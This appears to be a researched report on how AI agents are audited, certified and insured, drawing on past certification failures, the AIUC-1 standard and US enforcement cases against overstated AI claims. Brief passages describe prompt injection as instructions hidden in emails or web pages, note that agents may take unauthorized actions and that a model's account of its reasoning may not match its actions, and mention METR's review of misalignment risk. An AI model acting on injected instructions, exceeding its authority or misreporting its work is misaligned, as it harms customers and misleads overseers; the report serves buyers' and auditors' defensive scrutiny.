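In other cases, companies deliberately tailored the product to the test. The US government paid doctors to adopt certified electronic health record software. To be certified, the software had to handle standardized drug codes, which help pharmacies and doctors avoid confusing medicines. The Department of Justice alleged that the vendor eClinicalWorks had typed the 16 codes used in the certification test directly into its software instead of giving it access to the full database. It also alleged that the software didn't reliably check for dangerous drug interactions or keep an accurate log of what users did.

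eClinicalWorks and several of its staff agreed in 2017 to pay $155 million to settle the case, without any court finding that they were liable. The certifier hadn't exposed the problem. A software technician who had worked for New York City brought the lawsuit, and received about $30 million of the settlement. Here the tested software and the sold software could be identical and the test result still meaningless, because 16 known codes were a poor sample of all the drugs that a doctor might prescribe. If the tester had drawn new codes at random on the day, typing in the old ones would have been useless.

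In 2015 three antivirus testing organizations, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, jointly announced that the Chinese company Qihoo 360 had sent them products configured differently from those its users received. The test versions had a detection engine from another company, Bitdefender, switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off. In Qihoo's main markets the settings were reversed, which the testers said gave users considerably less protection and more false alarms.

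Qihoo admitted that the configurations differed. The testers withdrew all the awards and rankings they had given the company that year. A few days later they announced that Tencent, another Chinese company, had also submitted products with changes that improved its test results without helping ordinary users. The testers had an interest in publishing both cases, because people don't consult tests they no longer trust, but they also risked losing two large companies' business.

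### How aviation certifies software

Aviation has a far more demanding system. Manufacturers usually show that aircraft software is acceptable by following DO-178C, a standard that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and other regulators recognize. It sorts software by the harm a failure could cause. For Level A software, whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer has to meet 71 objectives. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, has 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none.

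The manufacturer has to write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. It also traces the code back to the requirements, to ensure that all of the code has a purpose. For Level A, someone other than the author has to do much of the checking.

Level A requires thorough tests, which must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program releases a brake only if conditions A, B and C are all true. Four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. Testing every combination would take eight. A decision with ten conditions needs as few as 11 tests rather than 1,024.

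Even so, the work is slow and expensive. *Test-Suite Reduction and Prioritization for Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Jones and Harrold, 2003) describes a product of about 20,000 lines of code whose required tests took seven weeks to run. After a change, the manufacturer has to work out which parts of the software are affected and check them again.

In *New Challenges in Certification for Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) judged that this approach had worked well. He explained that it aims at correctness rather than a measured failure rate. It therefore avoids the impossible task Butler and Finelli described, of testing software for a billion hours. Regulators accept evidence that the software does exactly what its specification requires, and rely on other analysis to show that the specification is safe.

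The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, showed the weakness of that arrangement. A flight control function called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The software was following Boeing's specification, which was itself dangerous. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), found that the documents Boeing submitted to the FAA hadn't evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

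Aviation also has a conflict of interest over payment, because the manufacturer pays for most of the certification work. The FAA even allows some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of it on the agency's behalf. Aviation differs most from the other markets in what happens after a failure. Accident investigators with legal powers publish their findings, and regulators can ground every aircraft of a type. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing around $20 billion, compared with the $200,000 that TRUSTe paid.

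### What carries over to AI agents

The seven schemes combine the four features in different ways, and none of them has a good answer to every question:

| Scheme | What the examiner tests | Who pays the examiner | Does it match what customers get? | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls | The company, directly or through a platform | Covers a past period | Peer review, discipline by the profession |
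| Common Criteria | A product against the vendor's security target | The vendor | Only in the evaluated configuration | Certifier can withdraw the certificate |
| US health records | Required software functions | The vendor | eClinicalWorks allegedly fitted its software to the test | $155 million settlement |
| Antivirus tests | Detection, speed and false alarms | Often the vendor | Not in Qihoo's case | Testers withdrew awards publicly |
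| TRUSTe seals | Privacy policies and practices | The website | Unknown when TRUSTe skipped annual reviews | $200,000 settlement |
| Aviation software | Development records, code and tests | The manufacturer | Yes, with checks after each change | Investigation, grounding |
| Gujarat audits, new system | Factory pollution | A central fund | Back-checks at the working factory | Regulator can penalize the factory |

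The eClinicalWorks case applies almost directly to agents, except that contamination can put the test answers into a model without anyone typing them in. An examiner, like a buyer running a trial, therefore needs tasks the vendor hasn't seen, and new ones for each round. Certifiers that publish their full test for the sake of openness could instead publish the method, some sample tasks and any retired tasks.

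Random assignment and central payment should also carry over, since they change the auditor's incentives and don't depend on how the product works. Getting vendors to accept them is difficult. The law required the factories in Gujarat to undergo an audit, whereas a vendor that dislikes a strict certifier can usually choose a more lenient one or go without certification. Large buyers could limit that choice by agreeing to recognize only certificates from auditors that a common body assigns and pays.

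Back-checks need some adjustment for agents, whose behaviour varies from run to run. An engineer who measures a chimney again and gets a very different reading has good reason to question the first one, but two auditors can test the same agent honestly and get different results. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, and two auditors each run it on 200 different tasks drawn from the same workload, their results will differ by up to about four points in 19 cases out of 20. A back-check that finds 92% after an auditor reported 95% is therefore no evidence of dishonesty. The checker should also inspect the auditor's records of individual runs, because invented or wrongly scored successes are much easier to identify there.

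Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle. If a vendor changes its agent every month, a certificate that lasts a year applies to an outdated version for about eleven months. Repeating the full examination after every update would be expensive, because supporting a claim of 99% reliability with 300 flawless runs each month would take 3,600 runs a year. A certifier could run a smaller set of tests after each update and repeat the full examination when the model changes or the agent gains new powers. The smaller set would catch a large drop in reliability but could easily miss a small one.

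The certifier also has to make sure it is testing the agent that customers use. The Qihoo case suggests that the certifier should open an ordinary customer account without telling the vendor and test the product supplied to that account. As in a buyer's trial, the vendor can see every request to its servers, but it is less likely to recognize the tests if the certifier runs them through several real customers' accounts, with those customers' permission.

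Aviation's methods don't transfer to the language model inside an agent. Nobody can fully specify the right response to every customer, and engineers can't trace a requirement to particular numbers among the billions that training produced. Testing every branch of the code also helps little, because much the same code runs whether the model's answer is good or terrible. Proposals for certifying machine learning in aircraft generally start with much narrower systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers models that stop learning before approval, which would rule out a product whose model keeps changing in service.

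The methods are more useful for the ordinary software around the model. A vendor can specify that no refund above $100 goes out without a clerk's approval, enforce that limit in conventional code and test it thoroughly. The limit holds even if the model misreads a request. An auditor can certify such a limit with much more confidence than a success rate, and the result stays valid when the model changes, as long as nobody alters the code or gives the agent another way to send money. The certificate wouldn't show that refunds of $100 or less are correct, so the buyer would still need to test those.

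Vendors and auditors will take these checks more seriously if failing them has significant consequences. When an agent certifier withdraws a certification, it could publish the decision and its reasons, as the antivirus testers did, and require the vendor to tell its customers. It could also compare reports from the same auditor to find copied conclusions, which a buyer with only one report could hardly detect.

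## Audits and certificates for AI agents

Intercom, Fieldguide and BlackLine all advertise the same certificate, AIUC-1. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched the standard behind it in 2025. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), an interview published by a law firm, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that the company provides a certificate and an insurance product as an intermediary between agent vendors and their customers. Each can give a buyer evidence on narrower points, but neither measures how often an agent succeeds.

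### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the requirements from the standard's release of 15 July 2026. There are 51 of them in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data away from another |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders attack the agent |
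| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

The four reliability requirements deal with hallucinations, meaning facts that a model has invented, and with tool calls, the requests through which an agent acts on other systems:

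- D001: the vendor has safeguards against hallucinations, such as fact-checking software, citations and flags on uncertain answers.
- D002: outside experts test for hallucinations at least every three months.
- D003: the vendor limits the agent to approved tools, checks the details of each call before it runs, caps transactions and keeps a log.
- D004: outside experts test, at least every three months, whether the agent takes unauthorized actions, reads restricted information or makes decisions beyond its intended scope.

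Neither these requirements nor the controls listed under them set a minimum success rate, a number of runs or a pass^k threshold. *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an undated copy of the control on myctrl.tools, requires the vendor to report the risks tested, the method, the findings and a timetable for repairs. AIUC reviews the evidence before it issues a certificate and may well refuse a vendor whose agent does badly, but a buyer can't tell from the requirements how badly the agent would have to do.

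The requirements also cover only part of what Rabanser and colleagues mean by reliability. They address some harmful failures, and flags on uncertain answers are related to predictability, but none of the four requirements addresses consistency. An agent that sometimes approves and sometimes denies the same refund request could meet all four, because both decisions are within its authority and it may not have made anything up.

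AIUC's submission gives an example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The vendor shows that the agent can use only approved payment tools and that the software caps the refund amount and records every call. An outside tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority. Passing this test doesn't show that refunds below the cap are correct.

Two vendors with the same certificate may have adopted different safeguards, because some parts of the standard are optional. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a vendor "should" have, such as caps on transactions, and others that it "may" have, such as human approval for sensitive actions. Some whole requirements are optional too, including one to flag high-risk outputs for human review and one to let users stop or redirect the agent.

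A large customer could still use the standard to get better evidence. The standard requires the vendor to list its agent's risks and to have outside experts test the high-risk outputs on that list every three months. The customer could ask the vendor to add wrong refunds to the list and to agree on the number of test runs and the highest acceptable error rate.

### Attack tests and quarterly retests

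Much of the outside testing is adversarial, meaning testers try to make the agent misbehave. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, describes a library of more than 5,000 scenarios in *AIUC-1 Explained*, but says that many are variants of the same attack and that their value depends on whether they suit the agent's tools and permissions.

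These results don't measure how often an agent succeeds at everyday work. If an agent handled 5,000 randomly chosen customer requests without a failure, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 0.06%. Resisting 5,000 attacks doesn't support that estimate, because the testers chose scenarios to resemble attacks, not everyday work. An agent could resist every attack and still misread one delivery address in ten. A buyer whose agent reads messages from strangers needs evidence that it both resists attacks and handles everyday work reliably.

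A certificate lasts 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Most audits are yearly, so these tests are more frequent, but agents change even faster. At its 2025 pace, Fin gets about 56 product updates between quarterly tests. It also resolves more than two million conversations a week, by Intercom's count. If an update introduced a fault the day after a test, Fin would resolve about 26 million conversations before outsiders tested it again. Intercom or its customers would have to catch the fault before then.

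Between tests, AIUC-1 relies on the vendor's own procedures. The vendor decides which changes need formal approval and tests those changes before release. AIUC's examples of such changes include a change of model, a material change to the agent's instructions and a 10% change in test performance. If a vendor adopted the 10% threshold, a change could lower its agent's success rate from 95% to 86% without needing approval on those grounds, even though the failure rate would nearly triple.

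In its submission, AIUC recommends that banks reassess an agent after changes to its model, instructions, tools, permissions or hosting, among other things. It prefers rechecking only the affected parts when the bank can show that the rest is unaffected. This works for a new payment tool but is much harder for a new model, which can change how the agent handles any request.

Mindgard found no published procedure for handling a vendor that fails a quarterly test, such as a deadline for repairs or a rule on suspension. A customer whose contract requires the vendor to stay certified should therefore add its own terms for a failed test, including how soon the vendor must report it.

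### ISO 42001 and the accountants' joint offering

ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. To get a certificate, a company has to show that it has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and reviews its own work. Schellman, which sells audits against both ISO 42001 and AIUC-1, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the first covers how a company governs AI as a whole, while the second covers whether it runs a particular agent responsibly.

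| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The company's system for managing AI | Safeguards for a named agent |
| Who tests the agent | The company, under its own procedures | AIUC, at least quarterly |
| Who approves the auditors | Accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who issues the certificate | The certification body | AIUC |
| How long it lasts | Three years, with yearly checks | 12 months |
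| Minimum success rate | None | None in the reliability requirements |

A company's AI management system can meet ISO 42001 even if its agent is poor, as long as the company assesses the risks, records the problems and follows its procedures for dealing with them. The certificate is better evidence of how the vendor will behave when something goes wrong than of how well the agent works. A vendor with a working management system should be able to name the person responsible for the agent, find the record of a failed run and show what it did after the last serious complaint.

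In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, announced a joint offering. They call it the "first comprehensive, independent review" of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 and AIUC-1.

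Combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense because a buyer would want to know both that the vendor protects its data and that someone has tested its agent with attacks. But neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1's reliability requirements set a minimum success rate. Unless the joint offering adds such a requirement, a vendor could complete both parts without publishing how many tasks its agent gets right. The AICPA's involvement may also lead buyers to assume that the examinations cover more than they do.

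### AIUC's many roles

The main criticism of AIUC-1 is that its division of roles creates a conflict of interest at every step. The researcher Zack Korman makes this argument, which the cybersecurity executive Zeltser cites in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. According to Zeltser, the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which accredited auditor to hire. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that certification makes available.

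AIUC confirms much of this in its submission. Accredited outside firms assess the controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI, the British standards body, likewise describes its part as an audit of operational controls. A well-known audit firm's name on a certificate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the firm tested the agent.

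According to Schellman, AIUC also helps the vendor find and close gaps before testing the agent. The auditor then carries out the full audit. The process takes most organizations four to eight weeks. AIUC is therefore testing an agent it has helped to prepare, and has reason to want its own advice to look good, although its help can improve the product and its testers can learn from seeing how the product works. International rules bar bodies that certify management systems, including ISO 42001 systems, from also acting as consultants on them.

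Which agents an audit covers matters as much as who conducts it. Zeltser objects that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", which leaves the vendor to decide what counts as one. AIUC proposed a definition to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, but no definition would determine which of a vendor's agents is audited. A vendor could obtain a certificate for an agent that only answers questions, then display that certificate on a page that also sells an agent that issues refunds.

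Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the agencies gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents.

That reply would be more persuasive if AIUC paid the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a licensed partner such as Beazley issues them and pays the claims, and AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on losses staying low. Suppose AIUC arranged policies with $10 million in premiums and earned a 15% commission, plus another 5% if claims stayed low. If claims reached $12 million in a year, the insurer would pay them, while AIUC would lose its $500,000 bonus but keep $1.5 million. AIUC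 could also lose the partnership if claims stayed high, so it has some reason to be careful, but much less than an insurer with its own money at stake.

The incentive also applies only when certified vendors buy the insurance. If they don't, losses from their agents don't affect AIUC's commission. Many failures that matter to customers also never become insurance claims, because a customer wrongly denied a $40 refund, for example, is more likely to give up than to sue.

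None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. In the earlier cases of lax certification, outsiders could compare the certifier's verdicts with other evidence, such as SiteAdvisor's ratings or the repeated pollution measurements in Gujarat. Someone outside AIUC could provide similar evidence for AIUC-1 by retesting a random sample of certified agents and publishing the results.

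AIUC makes modest claims for certificates. In its submission to financial regulators, it said that certification shouldn't imply "a guarantee of safety", and that a provider's certificate doesn't by itself show that an agent is properly configured for a particular bank. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can spread the same false confidence widely. AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance. Fieldguide made a much stronger claim when it announced that its certificate "validates" the safe operation of its agents in high-stakes work.

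### What agent insurance pays for

A vendor may present insurance as a sign that an insurer has judged its agent safe enough to cover. According to Mindgard, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, bought the first policy backed by AIUC-1. An insurer that covers an agent expects to make money at the price it charged. But insurers also cover bad drivers, at higher premiums and with lower limits, so a buyer who doesn't know the policy's terms can conclude very little about how safe the agent is.

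Liability insurance generally pays for losses that the policyholder is legally responsible for, so a vendor's policy protects its customers only indirectly. Suppose an agent sends $400,000 to the wrong accounts, and the vendor's policy has a $5 million limit. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of $50,000, the customer may recover only $50,000. A buyer should therefore read the limitation of liability in its contract before asking about insurance.

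Policies also differ in what triggers a payment. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported on cover that the start-up Armilla had developed with insurers at Lloyd's of London. A mistake alone wouldn't be enough for a claim. The policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from an initial 95% to 85%. Cover like this helps if an agent gets worse, but the policyholder still bears the cost of errors at the 5% rate the insurer expected from the start.

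A vendor's ordinary business insurance may not help either. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A buyer should ask for the wording of the vendor's policy and check whether it names the agent, whether it covers wrong actions as well as data breaches, and what the limit is for a single incident. If one faulty update affects 500 customers, they may have to share that limit.

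### What inside access adds

An examiner who can see a company's internal records may reach a different view from one who has only the published evidence. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals they shouldn't have. METR's method would also suit an audit of reliability, although this claim is about safety and has no bearing on whether an agent pays the right refund.

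METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of the company's safeguards or training. An auditor of a refund agent could make the same distinction. The agent may have caused few large losses because its controls work, or only because nobody has let it pay out more than $50. In the second case, the auditor's conclusion no longer applies once the customer raises the limit, so the report needs to explain the reason for that conclusion.

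METR's inside access also let it see some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report. These led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A company can have good reasons to withhold material, such as protecting customers' privacy or keeping useful details from attackers. An auditor who can't publish the material can still report whether it made the company look better or worse.

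METR was also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Reports on agents seldom include such a statement, although it is easy to write for a simple test. For example, an auditor who reports "no failures in 50 runs" can add that an agent with a 2% failure rate would pass this test more than a third of the time.

This kind of access depends on the company's cooperation, and sometimes on its resources. METR's inquiry into an incident at OpenAI involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, used about $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. Running many tests on a company's models would be expensive without such credits. They aren't payment for a favorable result, but an evaluator that relies on them needs the company's goodwill for its next inquiry. A central fund could reduce METR's dependence by paying for the computing, much as the fund in Gujarat paid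 for pollution audits.

### Who may claim to be independent

"Independent" can describe very different relationships. Schellman calls itself an "independent assessor only" for AIUC-1, meaning it doesn't advise the companies it audits, but those companies still choose it. AIUC is independent of the vendors whose agents it tests in that it's a separate company, but it earns money when they get certified and buy insurance.

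A reviewer described as "independent" can be a department of the company under examination. AIUC's submission defines assurance of a particular deployment as an assessment by a competent function that is independent of the agent's development and operation. A bank's internal audit team could meet that definition. Such a team may do excellent work and will know the bank's systems better than an outsider would, but a vendor that advertises an "independent review" by its own staff would mislead most buyers.

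Some auditors are subject to outside checks on their independence. Accountants who issue SOC 2 reports are subject to professional rules and peer review, and the bodies that certify companies under ISO 42001 can seek accreditation. BSI, for example, reports accreditation from three bodies for its ISO 42001 work. AIUC itself decides who may audit for AIUC-1, so, as Zeltser points out, the scheme depends on AIUC's own authority.

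Lawmakers have also begun to address AI audits, including in California's SB 813 and AB 1405, which were signed on 9 September 2026. If a vendor cites these laws in its marketing, the buyer should ask it to show that the examination meets the legal definition of a "covered audit" and that the relevant duties had taken effect when the auditor did the work.

A seller of audits has objected that the White House accord on AI of 29 September 2026 doesn't define independence. The seller might profit from a definition that excluded its competitors. But without any definition, a company can choose an auditor, pay it, take its advice on how to pass and then describe the result as independent.

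AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes plans in which governments license private organizations that compete to certify the developers of the most advanced AI, because developers would pick their own auditors. It would require liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money on their assessments.

For agents, this is a reason to ask what the insurer that pays the claims has checked, since it has more to lose than AIUC. But an insurer cares about the losses it has to cover, and it can protect itself by raising the premium or adding an exclusion without making the agent better. It also has little reason to publish what it learns. Compulsory insurance might discourage vendors from selling agents that cause large, provable losses, but it would do much less to prevent frequent small errors.

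### Questions for any report or certificate

A buyer should ask for the full report, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, because they can't answer most of these questions from a badge on a website. Vendors can list an AIUC-1 certificate in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and a listing may help a buyer confirm that the certificate exists.

- Which agent did the auditor examine? The report should name the product version, model, tools, permissions and data sources. Zeltser warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means that the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.
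- Which requirements applied? AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so the buyer needs the release date as well as a list of the optional requirements the vendor adopted.
- Did anyone run the agent, or did the auditor only read documents? Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements.
- How many ordinary tasks did the testers run, how many times each, and how many runs failed? If they ran only attacks, the buyer still has no evidence of a success rate.
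- What result would have meant a fail, and who set that threshold? A threshold chosen after the test is worth much less.
- What went wrong, and did the testers check the repairs? A report with no findings at all may mean that the test was too easy.
- What did the auditor see that the buyer can't? The auditor should be willing to state whether the missing evidence was favorable.
- Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what else does the auditor or certifier sell to the vendor?
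- What has changed since the examination? The buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results and a list of later changes to the model, instructions, tools and permissions.
- Can the buyer inspect records of individual runs? AIUC recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls, approvals and results, because a model's written account of its reasoning may not reflect what it did. With those records, the buyer can pick 30 runs at random and check whether they succeeded.

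## What regulators have found behind reliability claims

Regulators can demand evidence that buyers can only request from a vendor. American regulators' case files describe an accuracy score taken from a test on different material, an error rate that meant little without its definition, work credited to software but done by people whose role was not disclosed, and a product that nobody had properly tested.

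### The evidence an advertiser must already hold

Under US consumer protection law, a company must have evidence, which lawyers call substantiation, for a factual claim about its product before publishing it. The FTC's 1983 policy statement requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims and, if they cite a particular kind of proof, to have that proof. A vendor that advertises "95% in independent tests" therefore needs independent tests with that result. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. In its orders on AI products, the FTC asks for "competent and reliable evidence".

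The FTC requires vendors to have evidence for a claim when they advertise it. If a vendor guesses that its agent succeeds 95% of the time, advertises the figure, and a year later runs a careful test that gives 95%, it still broke the rule for that year, even though the claim was true. The FTC can therefore bring a case by asking what evidence the vendor had when the advertisement appeared, without measuring the agent's real success rate.

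The rule covers only factual claims. Courts usually treat a boast such as "the most dependable agent you'll ever hire" as puffery, which gives vendors a reason to stay vague. A true figure can also mislead. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) notes that, under FTC guidance, a claim may be deceptive if it holds only for certain users or conditions. Under the same guidance, a company can't simply blame the developer of its technology for failures, which matters for vendors that buy their models from other companies.

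### Workado's borrowed score

Workado sold a detector that judged whether a person or a language model had written a text. It advertised 98.3% accuracy on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and said the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The detector wasn't an agent, but an agent vendor could easily repeat the mistake behind the accuracy claim.

According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the model inside its product. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado took its 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students had also published results for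 non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model recognized AI-written text only 53.2% of the time.

The FTC's publicity did not distinguish between these two numbers. It gave the accuracy on general content as "just 53 percent", and the FTC's director of consumer protection said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% covers only AI-written texts. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model classified about 96% of the human texts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Still, the 53.2% was the relevant figure for a marketer who wanted to know whether a detector would catch AI-written copy, and neither figure is close to 98.3%.

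An agent vendor makes Workado's mistake if it advertises its product with a model developer's benchmark score when the product does different tasks in a different harness. The score may still be accurate for the benchmark's tasks.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado paid nothing, but each future violation could cost it up to $53,088. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company may make claims about how well its detectors work only if it has evidence sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also describe that evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim.

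For an agent, "quantity" would plausibly mean enough tasks and runs, "quality" would mean a fair choice of tasks and sound scoring, and "timeliness" would mean a test of the version now on sale. The order doesn't include these interpretations, and it binds only Workado, for its products that detect AI-made content. Buyers can still ask any vendor to publish the same kind of description.

### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

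Pieces Technologies sells hospitals software that summarizes patients' records for doctors and nurses. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised error rates below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit, for "severe" ones. In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement after an investigation found the metrics "likely inaccurate".

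Pieces calculated its rate with a classification that sorted errors by severity. A rate of severe errors leaves out less serious ones, so a hospital had to know which errors Pieces classified as severe. It also had to know what the 100,000 referred to. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements means one in every 5,000 summaries.

An earlier figure shows why the definition matters. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, which it guaranteed in its contracts. It later advertised a limit a hundred times lower. The product may have improved that much, or the company may have changed what it counted. The announcement also listed "human-in-the-loop supervision" among the system's methods, so a hospital would need to know whether Pieces counted errors before or after people corrected them.

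A claim of fewer than 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries needs, by the rule of three, about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors. At five minutes each, checking them would take one reviewer 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, so it had enough to check, but that total doesn't show how many anyone had checked.

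The settlement imposed no financial penalty, but if Pieces advertises a metric, it must disclose what the metric means and how the company calculated it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Pieces must also tell customers about the data or models behind its products, their intended uses and their known risks, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) explains that these duties run through 2029 and that the state will monitor Pieces periodically.

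Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement, which it said made no mention of safety. It also argued that the industry had no common way of classifying such errors, and that it had spent several years building one. Without a common standard, customers can't look up what "severe" means and depend on the vendor to explain it, though a company can't be blamed for failing to use a standard that doesn't exist. Paxton's office announced no error rate of its own, and the public still can't tell which side was right about the number.

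### The people behind Presto's voice agent

Presto Automation sold restaurants a voice agent that took drive-through orders. It told investors that the agent had "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and later that its "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, found that these rates counted only interventions by restaurant staff, so people elsewhere, mainly in the Philippines and India, could enter every order without lowering the rates.

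According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), every unit in use until September 2022 ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto, and Presto passed on that company's rates without verifying them. Presto then introduced its own version, in which software turned the customer's speech into text, a remote worker read the text and entered the order, and software spoke the confirmation. This version couldn't process any order without the worker. In a more advanced version that Presto began piloting in June 2023, workers still entered about 70% of orders.

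Presto executives knew about the problem. In January 2023, one of them objected that the company was telling investors its accuracy was above 95% when the AI was "doing NONE of the work". Even the narrower claim about restaurant staff overstated the performance of Presto's own technology. In December 2023, the company disclosed that staff had not intervened in 85% of orders on average, and that this figure reached 95% or more only at certain locations.

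Remote workers free a restaurant's own staff just as software does, so a restaurant might not have minded them. But somebody has to pay those workers, and the service gets worse if the vendor hires too few or withdraws them to save money. They may also see or hear customers' information. A buyer should therefore ask how often anyone steps in, including the vendor's employees and contractors, and what the success rate is for runs with no human involvement.

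Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC ordered it not to break the same rules again and, after considering its poor finances, imposed no civil penalty, according to The D&O Diary.

### What vendors tell their investors

Presto's filings after it learned of the SEC's investigation were far more informative than its marketing. In them, it disclosed its dependence on Hi Auto, its use of remote workers and the share of orders those workers entered. A buyer can look for similar admissions in the annual report of any publicly traded vendor. Risk sections often list almost every possible problem, so a general warning that AI makes mistakes is of little use. A specific statement, like Presto's that over 70% of orders needed a human agent, can be enough to establish whether a reliability claim is true. Private vendors seldom have to publish anything comparable.

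Lawyers now warn companies that claims about agents can get them into trouble with investors. In *Agent Washing*, Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and Rodel use the term "agent washing" more broadly than Gartner does, to cover both exaggerating an agent's autonomy or reliability and keeping quiet about known weaknesses, such as a need for human review. They note that a claim that an agent "handles onboarding" is easier to disprove than one that it "assists with analysis", because outsiders can compare the first claim with failure rates and the amount of human involvement. They advise companies to document support for such claims with tests, deployment records, limits on scope and rules for human review.

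A buyer would want to see nearly the same list. A vendor that follows the advice will already have these records on file. If a vendor says it has nothing to show, it may not have substantiated the claim for investors either.

### DoNotPay and Air AI

DoNotPay advertised its subscription service, which cost $36 every two months, as "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and the ability to sue anyone at the press of a button. Its website also credited the *Los Angeles Times* with calling the service astonishingly similar to a human lawyer. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a section of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

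*In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, an FTC complaint, alleges that the company never tested whether its service worked like a human lawyer. According to the complaint, employees hadn't checked the quality and accuracy of most of its legal features, and the company hadn't hired or retained any lawyers to do so. When a subscriber wanted to sue over an assault, the complaint says, the chatbot asked for a short phrase about the incident, answered any further questions with an irrelevant message about account settings, and produced a half-page letter.

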